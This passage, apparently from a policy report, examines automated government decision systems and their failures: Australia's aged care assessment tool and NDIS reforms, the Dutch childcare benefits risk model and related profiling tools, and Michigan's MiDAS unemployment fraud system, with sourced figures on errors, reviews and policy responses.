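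The government and its critics disagree about how well the department tested the tool. According to Aged Care Guide, a Senate hearing established that the department had not trialled the algorithm before the rollout or consulted care providers or consumer advocates before removing the override. The department told the Ombudsman that it had run 22,000 live trials of the questions in 2023, and that more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25 had informed changes to the algorithm. The Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. Both accounts can be true if the department tested the questions thoroughly but not the final scoring under the conditions that applied from November, when nobody could correct the scores.

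### Reviews, a Senate bill and a concession

Critics soon compared the reforms to Robodebt. On 9 February 2026 the independent MP Monique Ryan asked Rae in Parliament whether they were "just 'robo aged care'" (Egan 2026, *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm*). Peter Willcocks, a member of the government's own aged care advisory panel, made the same comparison. The Ombudsman announced an investigation in April.

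By early July more than 1,000 people had asked for a review of their assessment, according to Brown, in *Labor backs down on irreversible age care algorithm*. Aged Care Guide had reported these outcomes shortly before:

| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| Original decision affirmed | 92 |
| Decision varied or set aside | 132 |
| Request withdrawn | 215 |
| No legal standing | 102 |

Reviewers changed 59% of the 224 decisions they affirmed or altered. That rate is high, but it isn't an error rate for the tool, because people with the strongest grievances are the most likely to ask for a review, and the reviewed cases are a small share of the hundreds of thousands of assessments the department makes. The figures also don't separate cases in which an assessor entered something wrongly from cases in which the answers were right and the funding was still too low. Only the second kind would be evidence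 of a fault in the algorithm. The 215 withdrawals are ambiguous too, since some people may have got what they needed another way and others may have given up.

Ageing Australia, which represents care providers, said it had more than 150 examples of wrong outcomes, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*. Providers have a financial interest in higher funding levels, but they also see the people concerned up close.

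The government lacked the Senate votes to defend the ban on overrides. The opposition's aged care spokeswoman, Anne Ruston, introduced a bill to restore assessors' discretion. HelloCare (2026) reported that the bill would also require notices to explain how the department had used the tool, and give everyone assessed since November 2025 the right to seek another assessment. As Aged Care Insite describes the bill, an assessor could override the tool when it had underestimated someone's needs or priority. Overrides that mainly raise assessments would tend to increase spending, and would do little about the over-generous assessments that had worried the department.

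The Senate passed the bill on 2 July 2026 with the votes of the Coalition (the conservative opposition), the Greens and independents. Labor, the governing party, voted against it and had enough seats in the House of Representatives to stop it there.

Rae offered a concession the same morning. Assessment organisations would be able to refer a case to the "system governor", the head of the health department, if they believed the tool had not captured a person's needs. SBS News' *'Damning admission'* (2026) quotes Rae as saying that some people's complex circumstances "don't necessarily fit neatly into a framework". The Greens saw the concession as an attempt to get ahead of the defeat in the Senate, and the timing supports that view. Still, the minister had conceded that the tool could be wrong about someone even when used correctly, yet the assessor who met the person could not change the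 result.

In a report on 26 October, the Ombudsman said that without greater transparency the tool was a "technological black box". The Ombudsman recommended a law to let the officials who approve assessments substitute their own decision when a result was clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The department only "noted" this recommendation and pointed to its narrower referral process for exceptional circumstances, which the government expects to begin in January 2027.

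The department went further on transparency. On 6 October, shortly before the report came out, it published information about the classification algorithm. The Ombudsman welcomed this but could not yet tell whether outside experts could use it to reproduce a person's result. Reproducibility is a modest standard for a system of fixed rules, and the department had by then been allocating funding under these rules for 11 months.

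### What the disability Act changed

The government introduced its bill on the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) on 14 May 2026, within days of a budget that relied on large savings from the scheme. Parliament passed the bill on 19 August, and it became law the next day. The main argument for it was the rapid growth in spending. In *Legislation to secure the future of the NDIS passed by the Senate*, the minister, Mark Butler, said it would make the scheme safer, clearer and more sustainable. SBS News' *NDIS reforms set to become law* (2026) puts the forecast savings at A$37.8 billion over four years.

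Whether the Act hands decisions to software remained in dispute up to the final votes. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026) summarises what the Senate altered, and none of those amendments concerns decisions by computer. Several parts of the Act would nevertheless suit automation:

- From 1 January 2028, a standardised assessment of functional capacity, meaning what a person can and can't do, will determine who gets into the scheme.
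- From 1 April 2027, the agency that runs the scheme will start to prepare plans under a new framework.
- When it decides what to fund, the agency must treat the scheme's sustainability, and equity between people with similar needs, as core considerations.
- The minister can cut funding for whole types of support across many plans at once, subject to scrutiny by Parliament.

A human planner could carry out all of this, but the closer the rules come to a formula, the less the planner has to decide. The NDIS already has a structured assessment tool, I-CAN, which The Medical Republic lists among the automated systems the government needs to explain better. Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* describes a move towards software that generates budgets from such assessments.

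The amendments leave some room for human judgement. The head of the agency can reduce a plan's funding if the person has received compensation from elsewhere, a power the department calls very narrow. People who need continuous 24-hour care can apply for more money within 90 days of a ministerial cut, and the agency can grant it. As with the aged care concession, a rule covers everyone and officials may depart from it for a small group. How much freedom planners will have in ordinary cases may depend on later rules and staff instructions.

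The Act both narrows and protects the right to challenge a plan. Participants can ask for an unscheduled reassessment only if their capacity, support needs or living arrangements have changed significantly and lastingly. If the agency doesn't answer a request within 90 days, it now legally counts as refused, so the person can seek a review instead of repeatedly reapplying. The Senate also dropped a requirement that a change in living arrangements be unforeseen, which would have excluded people whose carers were known to be getting too old to cope.

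Robodebt's influence is clearest in the new rules on debt. The agency must tell a participant that a debt exists and why, allow 28 days for a reply, and then explain its decision on whether to recover the money. Robodebt's notices had not explained how debts were calculated. Participants have to keep payment records for three years, but they can offer other evidence if they don't have a record in the required form. Parliament therefore wrote some of the scandal's lessons into law, mostly for the recovery of money, where the new scheme resembles the old one. It required much less of the assessments that decide how much support a person gets.

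### Two Senate votes in one day

On 18 August 2026 the Senate passed the disability bill with its final amendments, and that afternoon it backed a Greens motion calling on the government to abolish the aged care tool. The motion, which The Greens' *Labor humiliation* (2026) prints in full, described the tool as untested and structurally flawed. It asked for a tested system, designed with clinical experts, in which a human could override the result. The motion therefore sought another automated system in the tool's place, since a human can only override a result that a system has produced.

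The motion had no legal force, so senators risked little by backing it. However, in July they had voted for a bill on the same subject that would have bound the government if the House had agreed. They knew the House would not agree, though, so that vote is weaker evidence of what they would have done with the power to decide.

Party support mattered more. The Coalition joined the Greens and independents against the aged care tool but supported the government on the disability bill, so the bill could pass both houses. The budget forecasts already included the savings from the disability changes, and rejecting the bill would have meant finding the money elsewhere. Restoring the aged care override would also have cost money, but only the government was accountable for that cost.

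The harm was also more visible in aged care. The tool had been setting people's funding for nine months, there were named patients and review figures, and the ABC television programme *Four Corners* had broadcast an investigation the night before the motion. The new disability plans had not started, so nobody could yet have received a bad one. The disability bill also contained other measures, including new fraud offences, a ban on kickbacks and protection for whistleblowers, which a senator could vote for without taking a view on software.

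These differences would all have pushed the votes in the same direction, so the two votes can't show which was decisive. Politicians probably hadn't forgotten Robodebt, because critics of both systems invoked it constantly. Party allegiance doesn't explain much either. Coalition governments ran Robodebt, and a Labor government set up the Royal Commission. But Labor also removed the aged care override and then voted against restoring it, while the Coalition campaigned for human judgement. In each case, the party in office defended the system its budget relied on.

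The day after the motion, People with Disability Australia warned the government against repeating the harm in the disability scheme, in *PWDA welcomes Senate rejection of automated aged care assessments*. The government has commissioned an independent review of how the aged care tool sets funding levels and priorities, and expects to table the report in Parliament in the first half of 2027. The new disability plans are due to start on 1 April, possibly before the report appears.

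## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal and the risk models that followed

Robodebt's software applied one fixed rule to everybody, whereas the Dutch tax authority, which also pays benefits, used a learned risk model to choose whose childcare benefit to examine. According to *System failure in the digital welfare state* (Bouwmeester, 2023), the authority wrongly labelled an estimated 26,000 parents as deliberate fraudsters between 2012 and 2018. The model only chose which files officials would open, though people often cite the scandal as a warning about algorithms. Laws, judges and the officials themselves determined what happened to the parents afterwards, so switching off the model could not change that.

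### How the model chose whose file to open

The Dutch state reimburses working and studying parents for part of the cost of registered childcare, from 33.3% for high incomes to 96% for low ones. It pays in advance and works out the exact entitlement later, so honest parents can end up owing money.

In 2013 the tax authority began to score applications and renewals with what it called the risk classification model. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), which draws heavily on an investigation by the Dutch Data Protection Authority, describes how it worked:

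1. The builders compared past applications that the authority had classed as correct with those it had classed as inaccurate, and built a model with several dozen weighted risk factors.
2. Each new application earned points for every factor it met, and the software added them up.
3. The software approved low-scoring applications automatically.
4. It sent the highest-scoring ones to an official for review, and the authority suspended the parent's payments.
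5. The official asked the parent for more evidence and could label the application fraudulent.

The official who reviewed a high-scoring application had no information about why it had scored highly. The tax authority maintained that the model was meant to find inaccurate applications, not fraud, but the official could label an application as fraud no matter how small the error was.

One factor in the risk model was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no". Suppose, with invented numbers, that officials review every application scoring 50 or more and that lacking Dutch citizenship adds 6 points. Two parents submit forms that are identical except for citizenship, and each scores 46 on the other factors. The Dutch parent keeps receiving payments, while the Ghanaian parent scores 52 and receives nothing until an official finishes the review. The Dutch government told Amnesty in 2021 that considering citizenship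 did not make nationality a risk factor. That is hard to accept, since the model raised some people's scores solely because they were not Dutch.

Officials also used nationality outside the model. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality. Some officials referred to families with Caribbean roots as an "Antillean nest". Removing the citizenship factor from the model would therefore have ended only some of the discrimination, and nobody has established how much.

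A model trained on an agency's past checks can also reproduce the agency's past suspicions. *Unsafe Social Welfare Systems*, by Enbergs, Nouws and Dobbe, describes a feedback loop in the tax authority's use of its "monitoring list" of people it suspected of fraud or gross negligence. Risk models flagged any new signal about anyone on the list and passed it to a caseworker, which made another finding of fraud more likely. Until 2019 the authority also used data from the list to train and test the models. People stayed on the list for 4.8 years on average.

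### How small errors became ruinous debts

The tax authority could reclaim the whole benefit if a parent had paid too little of their share of the childcare costs or paid it late, or if the contract with the childcare provider was missing a signature.

Suppose a low-income parent's childcare costs €20,000 a year. The benefit covers 96%, or €19,200, and the parent owes the remaining €800 but pays only €500. The real cost is therefore €19,700, the benefit should have been 96% of that, or €18,912, and the overpayment is €288. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the parent had to repay the full €19,200. By Bouwmeester's account, the authority could also add a fine of up to 100% of that amount, which would bring the debt to €38,400 for one year. A high-income parent who made the same mistake would have received only €6,660 and could lose no more than that before fines, so the rule cost the poorest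 families the most.

Many parents then had to pay at once. The authority assumed deliberate intent or gross negligence, without checking, if it had labelled a parent a fraudster and the parent had received more than €10,000 in a year or owed more than €3,000 in total. Parents judged this way could not repay in instalments. Staff at the national debt collection centre also refused personal payment plans to parents whose files had a tick in a box marked "1x1". Enbergs and colleagues explain that the tick meant somebody needed to assess the case further, but the collectors took it as proof of fraud.

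Parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer. The tax authority also had a financial reason to keep going, since it had to show that its fraud detection recovered enough money to cover its cost. Robodebt's officials faced similar pressure because the scheme's savings were already in the budget.

The law and the courts supported the authority for years. The Council of State, the highest administrative court in these cases, accepted that the statute required the all-or-nothing rule and changed its mind only in October 2019. The Council also advises on bills, and had urged the government to reserve the word "fraud" for deliberate deception. The cabinet declined, and a social security law that took effect in January 2013 treated a culpable failure to provide information as fraud, so mistakes could also count.

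In the spring of 2013, another scandal helped to harden attitudes further when the Dutch press reported that criminal groups had used false addresses to claim benefits for Bulgarians. The government had checked too little, and in May the responsible state secretary responded with nine measures, which included withholding advance payments where the risk of fraud seemed high and making more use of risk profiles.

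If the tax authority had instead picked the same number of files at random, the recovery rule would still have ruined families, but different ones, and fewer of them foreign. If it had kept the model but reclaimed only the €288, the selected families would have received a frightening letter and gone a few months without payments. That would have been hard on a poor family but would probably not have led to evictions. The model mainly determined which families suffered, and the recovery rule determined how much. Amnesty's report, which concentrates on the model, calls it a "small but important" aspect of the scandal.

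### Exposure, resignation and fines

In 2016 and 2017, four public bodies warned that the benefits system could quickly get people into serious financial trouble. In August 2017, the National Ombudsman reported that 232 families had been treated disproportionately harshly. The authority kept using the model after the scandal became widely known in 2018.

The Data Protection Authority published its findings on nationality in July 2020, and the tax authority stopped using the model around that time. Parliament appointed a committee of inquiry the same month. The committee's report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, concluded in December 2020 that the state had wronged the parents on a scale without precedent. The cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021 and admitted that the tax authority had been more likely to investigate parents with a foreign or second nationality. An election was already due two months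 later, and Prime Minister Mark Rutte also led the next government.

The Data Protection Authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million in December 2021 for its unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data. It fined the tax authority another €3.7 million in April 2022 over a database of fraud signals. Both sums stayed within the state, so the fines probably mattered more as public findings than as a deterrent.

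A second parliamentary inquiry looked beyond the tax authority to anti-fraud policy and public services more broadly. Its 2024 report, *Blind to People and the Law*, found that politicians and the media had come to think and speak more harshly of benefit recipients and people with a migration background, and had often presented mistakes as deliberate abuse by foreigners. By July 2025 the government was planning milder penalties for mistakes with benefits, according to a headline on NL Times' *benefits scandal* page.

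### Compensation, and payments to people who were not victims

In December 2020 the government promised at least €30,000 to every parent whom the tax authority had wrongly accused of fraud. It had expected several thousand victims. Nearly 70,000 people have since registered and 44,000 have received compensation. In January 2025 NL Times reported a warning that the compensation process could take 20 years unless the government intervened.

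In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 of the 44,000 were not victims. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) explains how this happened. The government presumed that the tax authority had been biased if it had stopped a parent's benefit without a "stop letter", which would have given the parent a chance to respond. The authority's records showed that many compensated parents had received such letters. NRC's sources claimed that successive state secretaries knew of the records but blocked their use, fearing accusations that the government was treating parents unfairly again.

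The ministry did not explicitly deny this. It said it had at first assumed the letter records were incomplete and had chosen to believe the parents, and that it could not say how many payments were wrong without reassessing every file. The Government Audit Service has since confirmed that the records are accurate, but they show only that the authority wrote to a parent. The recovery rule worked the same way whether or not a letter arrived, so some of the 20,000 may still have lost far more than they owed.

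If NRC's figure is right, the state paid out at least €600 million on a mistaken basis, and at most 24,000 of the 44,000 were victims. That 24,000 is close to Bouwmeester's 26,000, though the two figures may not count the same people. The scandal changed how ministers and senior officials treated these particular parents. They were so anxious not to repeat the injustice that they discounted evidence in their own files, as their predecessors had done when the evidence favoured the parents.

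### SyRI and the law on pooling data

The scandal came to a head in 2020, the same year that a court ruled on another system, SyRI (System Risk Indication). SyRI combined data that several public bodies held on taxes, benefits, work and housing to flag people who might be committing fraud. In February, the district court in The Hague ruled that the legislation behind it breached the right to privacy in the European Convention on Human Rights, and the government stopped using SyRI (NL Times, 2023). The court objected that nobody outside the government could check how SyRI reached its results, but it did not forbid the government to combine data to find fraud.

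Robodebt failed in court because no statute authorised it. SyRI had a statute, but Dutch judges can set aside an act of parliament that conflicts with a human rights treaty. A Dutch government therefore has to pass a law and also show that it contains enough safeguards. Australia has no federal charter of rights that would let its courts set aside legislation in this way.

In April 2020, about two months after the ruling, the government sent parliament a bill to let public bodies, and in some cases private ones, pool personal data in permanent partnerships. Officials had begun work on it before the ruling and continued afterwards. The lower house approved the bill in December 2020, the same month the committee on childcare benefits reported. Critics called it "Super SyRI", and the Data Protection Authority advised the Senate to reject it. The Senate passed it in 2024, and it took effect in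 March 2025.

The law covers only the partnerships it names, which deal with organised crime, financial crime, unexplained wealth, and people with complex care and safety problems. It is therefore narrower than its nickname suggests. A partnership could use it to share and analyse data without scoring anybody. Still, the state now has a firmer legal basis for combining records about individuals than it had before it lost the SyRI case.

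### The algorithm register and the tools that run the compensation scheme

In December 2022 the government opened a public register in which agencies describe the algorithms they use. An entry typically gives the algorithm's purpose, data, method and legal basis, and the role of staff. For the first time, the public could look up many of these systems without a court case or a freedom of information request.

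The Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme, a state commission on discrimination set up in 2022 partly because of the childcare scandal, calls the register incomplete in *Principes voor profilering* (2026) because agencies decide for themselves whether to register a system and how to classify it. A childcare fraud model could therefore exist without appearing in the register.

The Algorithm Register shows that the benefits agency uses automated tools to compensate the parents it wronged. The entry *Overview of the status of those affected* describes a tool, in use since December 2021, that tracks where each parent is in the process. It detects duplicate applications, checks whether a parent is under guardianship or lives abroad, alerts staff when a parent has no personal caseworker, and helps decide which team handles the case. The *UHT Attender* entry describes another tool, in use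 since September 2022, that selects which parents receive a letter or a contact card. Staff check samples of its output before the letters go out. Other tools pass information to support organisations and identify children who qualify for a payment of their own.

Unlike the 2013 model, these tools apply rules taken from legislation and do not estimate whether anyone is dishonest. With nearly 70,000 registrations, the delays would probably be worse without them. The agency lists "limited human judgement" as a drawback and has staff review unusual cases. A mistake could not create a debt, but it could still leave a parent waiting for a letter that never comes, a familiar problem for these families.

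### Probation and police tools

Other agencies meanwhile kept scoring people. The student finance agency DUO used a profile to choose which students to check for falsely claiming the higher grant for those living away from home. Advalvas' *‘Stop met DUO-achtige opsporing van fraude’* (2026) recounts how research in 2023 showed that DUO had mostly targeted students with a migration background. DUO apologised in 2024, and the government decided to refund more than 10,000 students. These checks came to light five years after the childcare scandal became public.

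In February 2026 the justice ministry's inspectorate reported on the probation service, Reclassering Nederland, which uses algorithms in about 44,000 cases a year to estimate whether a suspect or convicted person will reoffend. Judges use its advice when they pass sentence or decide on early release. Dutch News' *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026) lists the faults in one of the tools, OxRec:

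- Since 2018 the service had applied the formula for suspects to convicted people and the formula for convicted people to suspects.
- The tool did not take proper account of drug use and left out serious psychological problems.
- It relied on old data about Swedish prisoners.

The Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid's *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026) reports that about a quarter of recommendations had a wrong risk estimate, while Dutch News gives 20%. If the rate was a quarter across all 44,000 cases, about 11,000 people a year received a wrong estimate. Most of the errors understated how dangerous people were, so the public bore much of the risk, although the service's director could not rule out that some people had received longer sentences.

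Swapping two formulas is an elementary mistake that anyone could have found by comparing the code with the published formulas. Probation officers signed the advice for more than seven years without noticing, probably because a wrong percentage looks no different from a right one. The service has suspended the tools while it reviews whether and how to use risk assessment, and it could still repair, replace or withdraw them.

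The Dutch police stopped using two prediction tools. One, RTI-G, which they had used since 2015, estimated whether a particular person would become violent. Research by the journalism platform Follow the Money, cited in Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Police cease using algorithm that predicts future violent behaviour*, found that until mid-2017 the tool gave people of Antillean, Moroccan or Somali background consistently higher scores. The police withdrew it in August 2023, citing doubts about its usefulness.

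The other, the Crime Anticipation System (CAS), forecast where crime would occur. According to the Algorithm Register's entry *Crime Anticipation System (CAS)*, the software divided each police team's area into squares of 125 by 125 metres. It counted the incidents of a given type of crime in and around each square over the previous 12 weeks, and the known suspects living nearby. A logistic regression turned these counts into a probability, and the team saw the riskiest squares and times on a map. Until 2022 the police also fed in neighbourhood statistics such as income. Because CAS learned from reported crime, it could not account for offences in places where people don't call the police.

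The police began to phase CAS out on 1 December 2025 after ten years of use. The justice minister, Van Weel, told parliament in *Vragen van het lid El Abassi (DENK)* (2026) that its exact operational value was unclear and that it no longer met the police's own standards for algorithms. The police had begun to tighten those standards about 18 months earlier. Fixing CAS would have cost more than it was worth. The minister said that the police had received concerns about discrimination, mainly from Amnesty, but no sign that it had occurred. Because nobody had publicly established that CAS did harm, it was not strictly a visible failure. The police dropped it in a routine review, which they might not have held without the scandals elsewhere in government.

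The public register entry had recorded the end of CAS since 12 December, but the news broke only ten weeks later, in late February, when the national newspaper NRC reported that the police had "quietly" abandoned it.

Van Weel saw no need for a further ban, because the European Union's AI Act already prohibits using a profile alone to predict that someone will commit a crime. The police still use predictive models, computer vision and large-scale data analysis, according to the AI Justice Atlas, an Oxford University project.

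### The call to stop profiling, and the government's answer

On 7 May 2026 the state commission called on the government to stop its current data-driven profiling and limit its further spread. The commission defines such profiling as selecting and categorising citizens by characteristics or behaviour derived from data. It found that agencies profile more and more often, that laws and supervision lag behind, and that one agency after another scrutinises the same groups. Dutch equal-treatment law gives these groups little protection because it mostly does not cover government acts such as choosing someone for an extra check. The commission proposed checking people at random or checking everyone instead.

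Random checks can find fewer errors than a risk model and trouble more people whose files are in order. Suppose an agency pays 100,000 people, 5% of their files contain an error, and staff can check 10,000. Random checks would find about 500 errors and trouble 9,500 people whose files are in order. A model that selects files with twice the average error rate would find 1,000 errors and trouble 9,000 people, but most of those 9,000 could come from one minority, year after year.

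This trade-off exists only if the model selects files better than chance, and the commission found that agencies often had no evidence that it did. To get that evidence, an agency has to check some files at random as well, or run a trial, as Amsterdam did with its welfare screening model. The argument for random checks is strongest where selection itself causes harm, as it did when the tax authority stopped parents' payments before looking at their files. If payments continued during a check and the agency reclaimed only what people owed, an unfair selection would do much less damage, and a total halt to profiling would be harder to justify.

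The government has neither accepted nor rejected the proposal. On 10 June the MP Beckerman asked it to carry out the commission's recommendations (Beckerman, *Motie van het lid Beckerman*, 2026). On 2 July the interior minister, Pieter Heerma, wrote that the cabinet would answer the profiling report together with the commission's final report, but could not yet say when (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, *Brief van de minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*, 2026). In its next progress letter, in mid-October, the ministry was still discussing the planning of that answer.

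Heerma did offer smaller steps, which would correct profiling but let agencies continue it. A project team will spend four years helping agencies apply a "discrimination test" to their own work, and a draft bill to extend equal-treatment law to government acts is due in the first half of 2027. Mirko Noordegraaf, the commission's former vice-chair, told senators in September that agencies do change their policies after taking the test, but that it should be more compulsory, according to the Eerste Kamer's *Gesprek over tegengaan discriminatie en racisme* (2026).

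### What the Netherlands withdrew and what it kept

| Level | What has happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Function: risk scores for childcare benefit | The tax authority switched the model off in 2020 | Withdrawal, as far as the public record shows |
| System: childcare benefit | Software still processes benefits; the courts dropped the all-or-nothing rule | Repair |
| Agency: benefits | New rule-based tools help to run the compensation scheme | Modest expansion |
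| Agency: police | Two prediction tools gone, others still in use | Withdrawal of the two tools; overall direction unclear |
| Agency: probation | All risk algorithms on hold since February 2026 | Undecided |
| Government | SyRI gone, but a new data-pooling law and more profiling | Expansion, with more supervision |

The withdrawals of individual tools are well documented, but the evidence of expansion across the government is weaker. The Netherlands Court of Audit found in 2024 that agencies were increasingly using data and algorithms, and the commission concluded in 2026 that profiling was increasing too. However, nobody has a complete count from before 2018, and the register could not provide one because it opened four years after the scandal broke. Profiling might also have spread even faster without the scandal.

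The scandal's clearest effect on later automation was that officials began checking it for faults. The inspectorate examined the probation service as part of a wider study of government algorithms after the childcare and student grant scandals. Without that study, judges might still be receiving estimates from the wrong formula.

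## MiDAS in Michigan: the fraud function stopped and the computer system stayed

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. Unlike the Dutch risk model, which only picked files for an official to open, MiDAS picked out unemployed people as suspects, questioned them, declared them guilty of fraud and began to collect the money, often before any staff member had looked at the case. The agency stopped the automatic fraud findings in August 2015 but kept MiDAS as its main computer system until November 2026.

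### Why the state wanted it

The 2008 recession left Michigan short of money. Unemployment had peaked at 15.3%, and by 2010 the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion, according to Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*. State auditors had also found that the agency might have overlooked millions of dollars in overpayments and had not collected fraud penalties for more than three years. MiDAS, which cost $47 million, was partly a response to the complaint that the agency was too lenient.

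CSG Government Solutions, a consulting company, advised the agency on fraud and then managed the MiDAS project. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, CSG urged the agency to change a culture in which staff hesitated to find fraud because they thought doing so was too hard on claimants. But it also suggested that the software only recommend a decision for an examiner to review, and that the questionnaire make clear that the inquiry was about fraud. The agency let the software decide and left the clearer wording out of its new form.

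The agency also cut its staff. In one August it answered fewer than 10% of more than a million calls while preparing further layoffs, according to Cournoyer's *Jobless Feel Pain as Michigan Cuts Unemployment Workers*. At that rate, most people calling about a confusing letter could not have got through.

### How a mismatch became a fraud finding

MiDAS compared the wages employers reported with what claimants had said about their work. When the two disagreed, it issued a questionnaire. Claimants had 14 days to answer on paper, or 10 if they had chosen to deal with the agency online. If no answer came, the software recorded that the person had knowingly misled the agency.

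Patti Jo Cahoo stopped claiming benefits in June 2013. The agency posted a questionnaire to her online account in May 2014, and she didn't answer. A year later it demanded that she repay $7,095 in benefits and pay $28,380 in penalties. She admitted that she had deleted some of the agency's emails because she was no longer claiming benefits.

Claimants who answered the questionnaire were not much safer. The form was multiple choice, and certain answers led to a finding of intentional fraud even if the claimant also indicated that any false information was unintentional. Fraud depends on intent, and MiDAS had no way to assess it. Judge David Lawson called the system "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". It followed fixed "logic trees", which the agency wrote and a contractor, FAST Enterprises, coded.

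The agency created some of the mismatches itself. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and the agency spread them evenly over the weeks, as Robodebt spread a year's income over fortnights. Khadija Cole's file shows wages of $733.45 and an overpayment of $362 in each of 13 weeks in spring 2014. The overpayments totaled $4,706, and the agency added a penalty of $18,824. Cole later admitted fraud in a bankruptcy settlement, so her file is evidence of how the agency calculated, not of her innocence. Michigan's penalty was twice the overpayment, or four times if the overpayment was $500 or more, whereas Robodebt's was 10%.

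Other mismatches came from missing records. Some of Michigan's data was corrupted or lost when the state moved it from a 30-year-old mainframe, according to a Detroit Free Press article that Government Technology reprinted as *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*. MiDAS also could not read documents that staff had scanned into another system, so it could accuse people of concealing facts they had reported. Robert Kester, a landscaping worker, had told the agency he had quit his job, and the agency's own representative confirmed this at his hearing. The software also reopened claims from as far back as 2007, about which few people would have expected more questions.

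After a fraud finding, the claimant had 30 days to appeal. MiDAS then sent a demand for repayment with penalties and interest, and if the person did not pay, it had the tax authorities hand over their refunds. If the refunds did not cover the debt, the agency took part of their wages. Some people said they first learned of the accusation when a refund failed to arrive. Grant Bauserman protested in time against a demand for $19,910, but the agency still took his tax refund in June 2015. The Michigan Supreme Court, in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), records that three months later the agency declared its findings void and returned the money.

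FAST and CSG argued in court that people, not software, had decided most of the plaintiffs' cases, because employees' names appeared in the files. Lawson replied that staff had applied the same logic trees, which required a fraud finding when a questionnaire went unanswered. One plaintiff, Hyon Pak, had answered questionnaires by hand in 2012, before MiDAS existed. In December 2014 an employee typed in those answers, and about four hours later the software had found fraud and closed the cases.

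### How many findings were wrong

The agency reviewed its findings in stages, and people often quote the results as if they measured the same thing.

| Findings reviewed | Cases | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| First review, December 2016: decided by computer alone | 22,427 | 93% |
| Final review, August 2017: decided by computer | 40,195 | 85% |
| Final review: computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
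| Final review: all cases | 62,784 | 70% |

The first row comes from FOX 17's *State overturns thousands of unemployment fraud cases, repays millions* (2016). The next two come from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), and the overall rate comes from WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017). The final review covered only people who had not appealed. The 44% error rate for cases that went to an investigator is very high, though it is about half the rate for the computer alone. The investigators may have caught some mistakes, or their cases may have been stronger to begin with.

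A person could still owe money after a reversal. The agency said that in most reversed cases the claimant had been overpaid but had not intended fraud. Staff also reversed findings that rested on averaged wages unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, and employers often did not. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) attributes 72% of the reversals in one part of the review to averaging. Some of those people may have hidden income that the agency could no longer prove. But the state had accused all of them of deliberate fraud, and in 70% of cases it could not support the accusation.

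The number of people wrongly accused is less certain. The early official figure of at least 20,000 covered only the first review. Carr and others put the total at about 40,000, but in early 2017 the agency used that number for everyone whose case it was reviewing, rightly accused or not. It later raised that count to 49,910 people. The 44,000 reversals are cases, and one person could have several. If the reversed cases were spread among people in the same way as the rest, they would involve about 32,000 people, not counting those who had already won on appeal. So 40,000 is probably a little high, but much closer than 20,000.

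### How errors brought in money

Repaid benefits went back to the trust fund that had paid them. Penalties and interest went into a separate account that the agency could spend on its own administration. An alleged overpayment of $1,000 could therefore return $1,000 to the trust fund and add $4,000 to the agency's account. A false finding brought in as much money as a true one if the person paid, and people who never saw the notice could not contest the finding.

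*Contingent Fund, Penalty and Interest Account* (Gielczyk, 2019), a brief for state legislators, shows that the account's yearly income rose from $26.7 million in the year before MiDAS launched to $61.0 million in 2015–16. Its balance rose from $3.1 million in 2011 to $160.1 million in 2018. MiDAS does not explain all of this growth. Income had already doubled in the three years before the launch, employers also paid penalties into the account, and the agency spent little of the money because federal funds covered most of its administration.

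Gielczyk wrote that nobody knew how much of the increase came from people wrongly accused. The Michigan League for Public Policy, a research and advocacy group, attributed the increase largely to false findings. But the agency refunded only $20.8 million after its review, while the account took in about $138 million in the first three years of MiDAS. In many of the reversed cases, the agency had never collected the penalty. False accusations therefore probably produced less than half of the income, unless the agency refunded far less than it had wrongly collected.

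A 2015 law also allowed the state to pay for job training from the account, and in 2016–17 the state used $5 million of penalty income in place of ordinary tax revenue in one training programme. It had begun to rely on the account before it knew how many of the fraud findings were false.

### What ended in 2015 and what continued

By the spring of 2014, judges hearing appeals were throwing out fraud findings, and some named MiDAS as the cause. State auditors reported in 2016 that judges had upheld only 8% of the fraud findings that claimants appealed, compared with 21% of the agency's other decisions (FOX 17, *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed*, 2016). The backlog of appeals passed 26,000 in April 2015. Jennifer Lord, a lawyer for claimants, argued that the agency should have switched off the automatic findings a year earlier.

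The agency stopped MiDAS's fraud function on 7 August 2015, two months after an Auditor General's report. Three days later, Michigan Public's *Michigan's unemployment system is an automated mess* (2015) reported that officials still described MiDAS as saving money and rooting out fraud.

From then on, only trained staff could determine that someone had committed fraud. The agency could stop automating this one function because its examiners had made such decisions before. MiDAS as a whole was much harder to give up. The agency ran its claims, payments and collections on it, and had moved its records out of the old mainframe, losing some of them. Replacing MiDAS would take years, so the agency repaired it.

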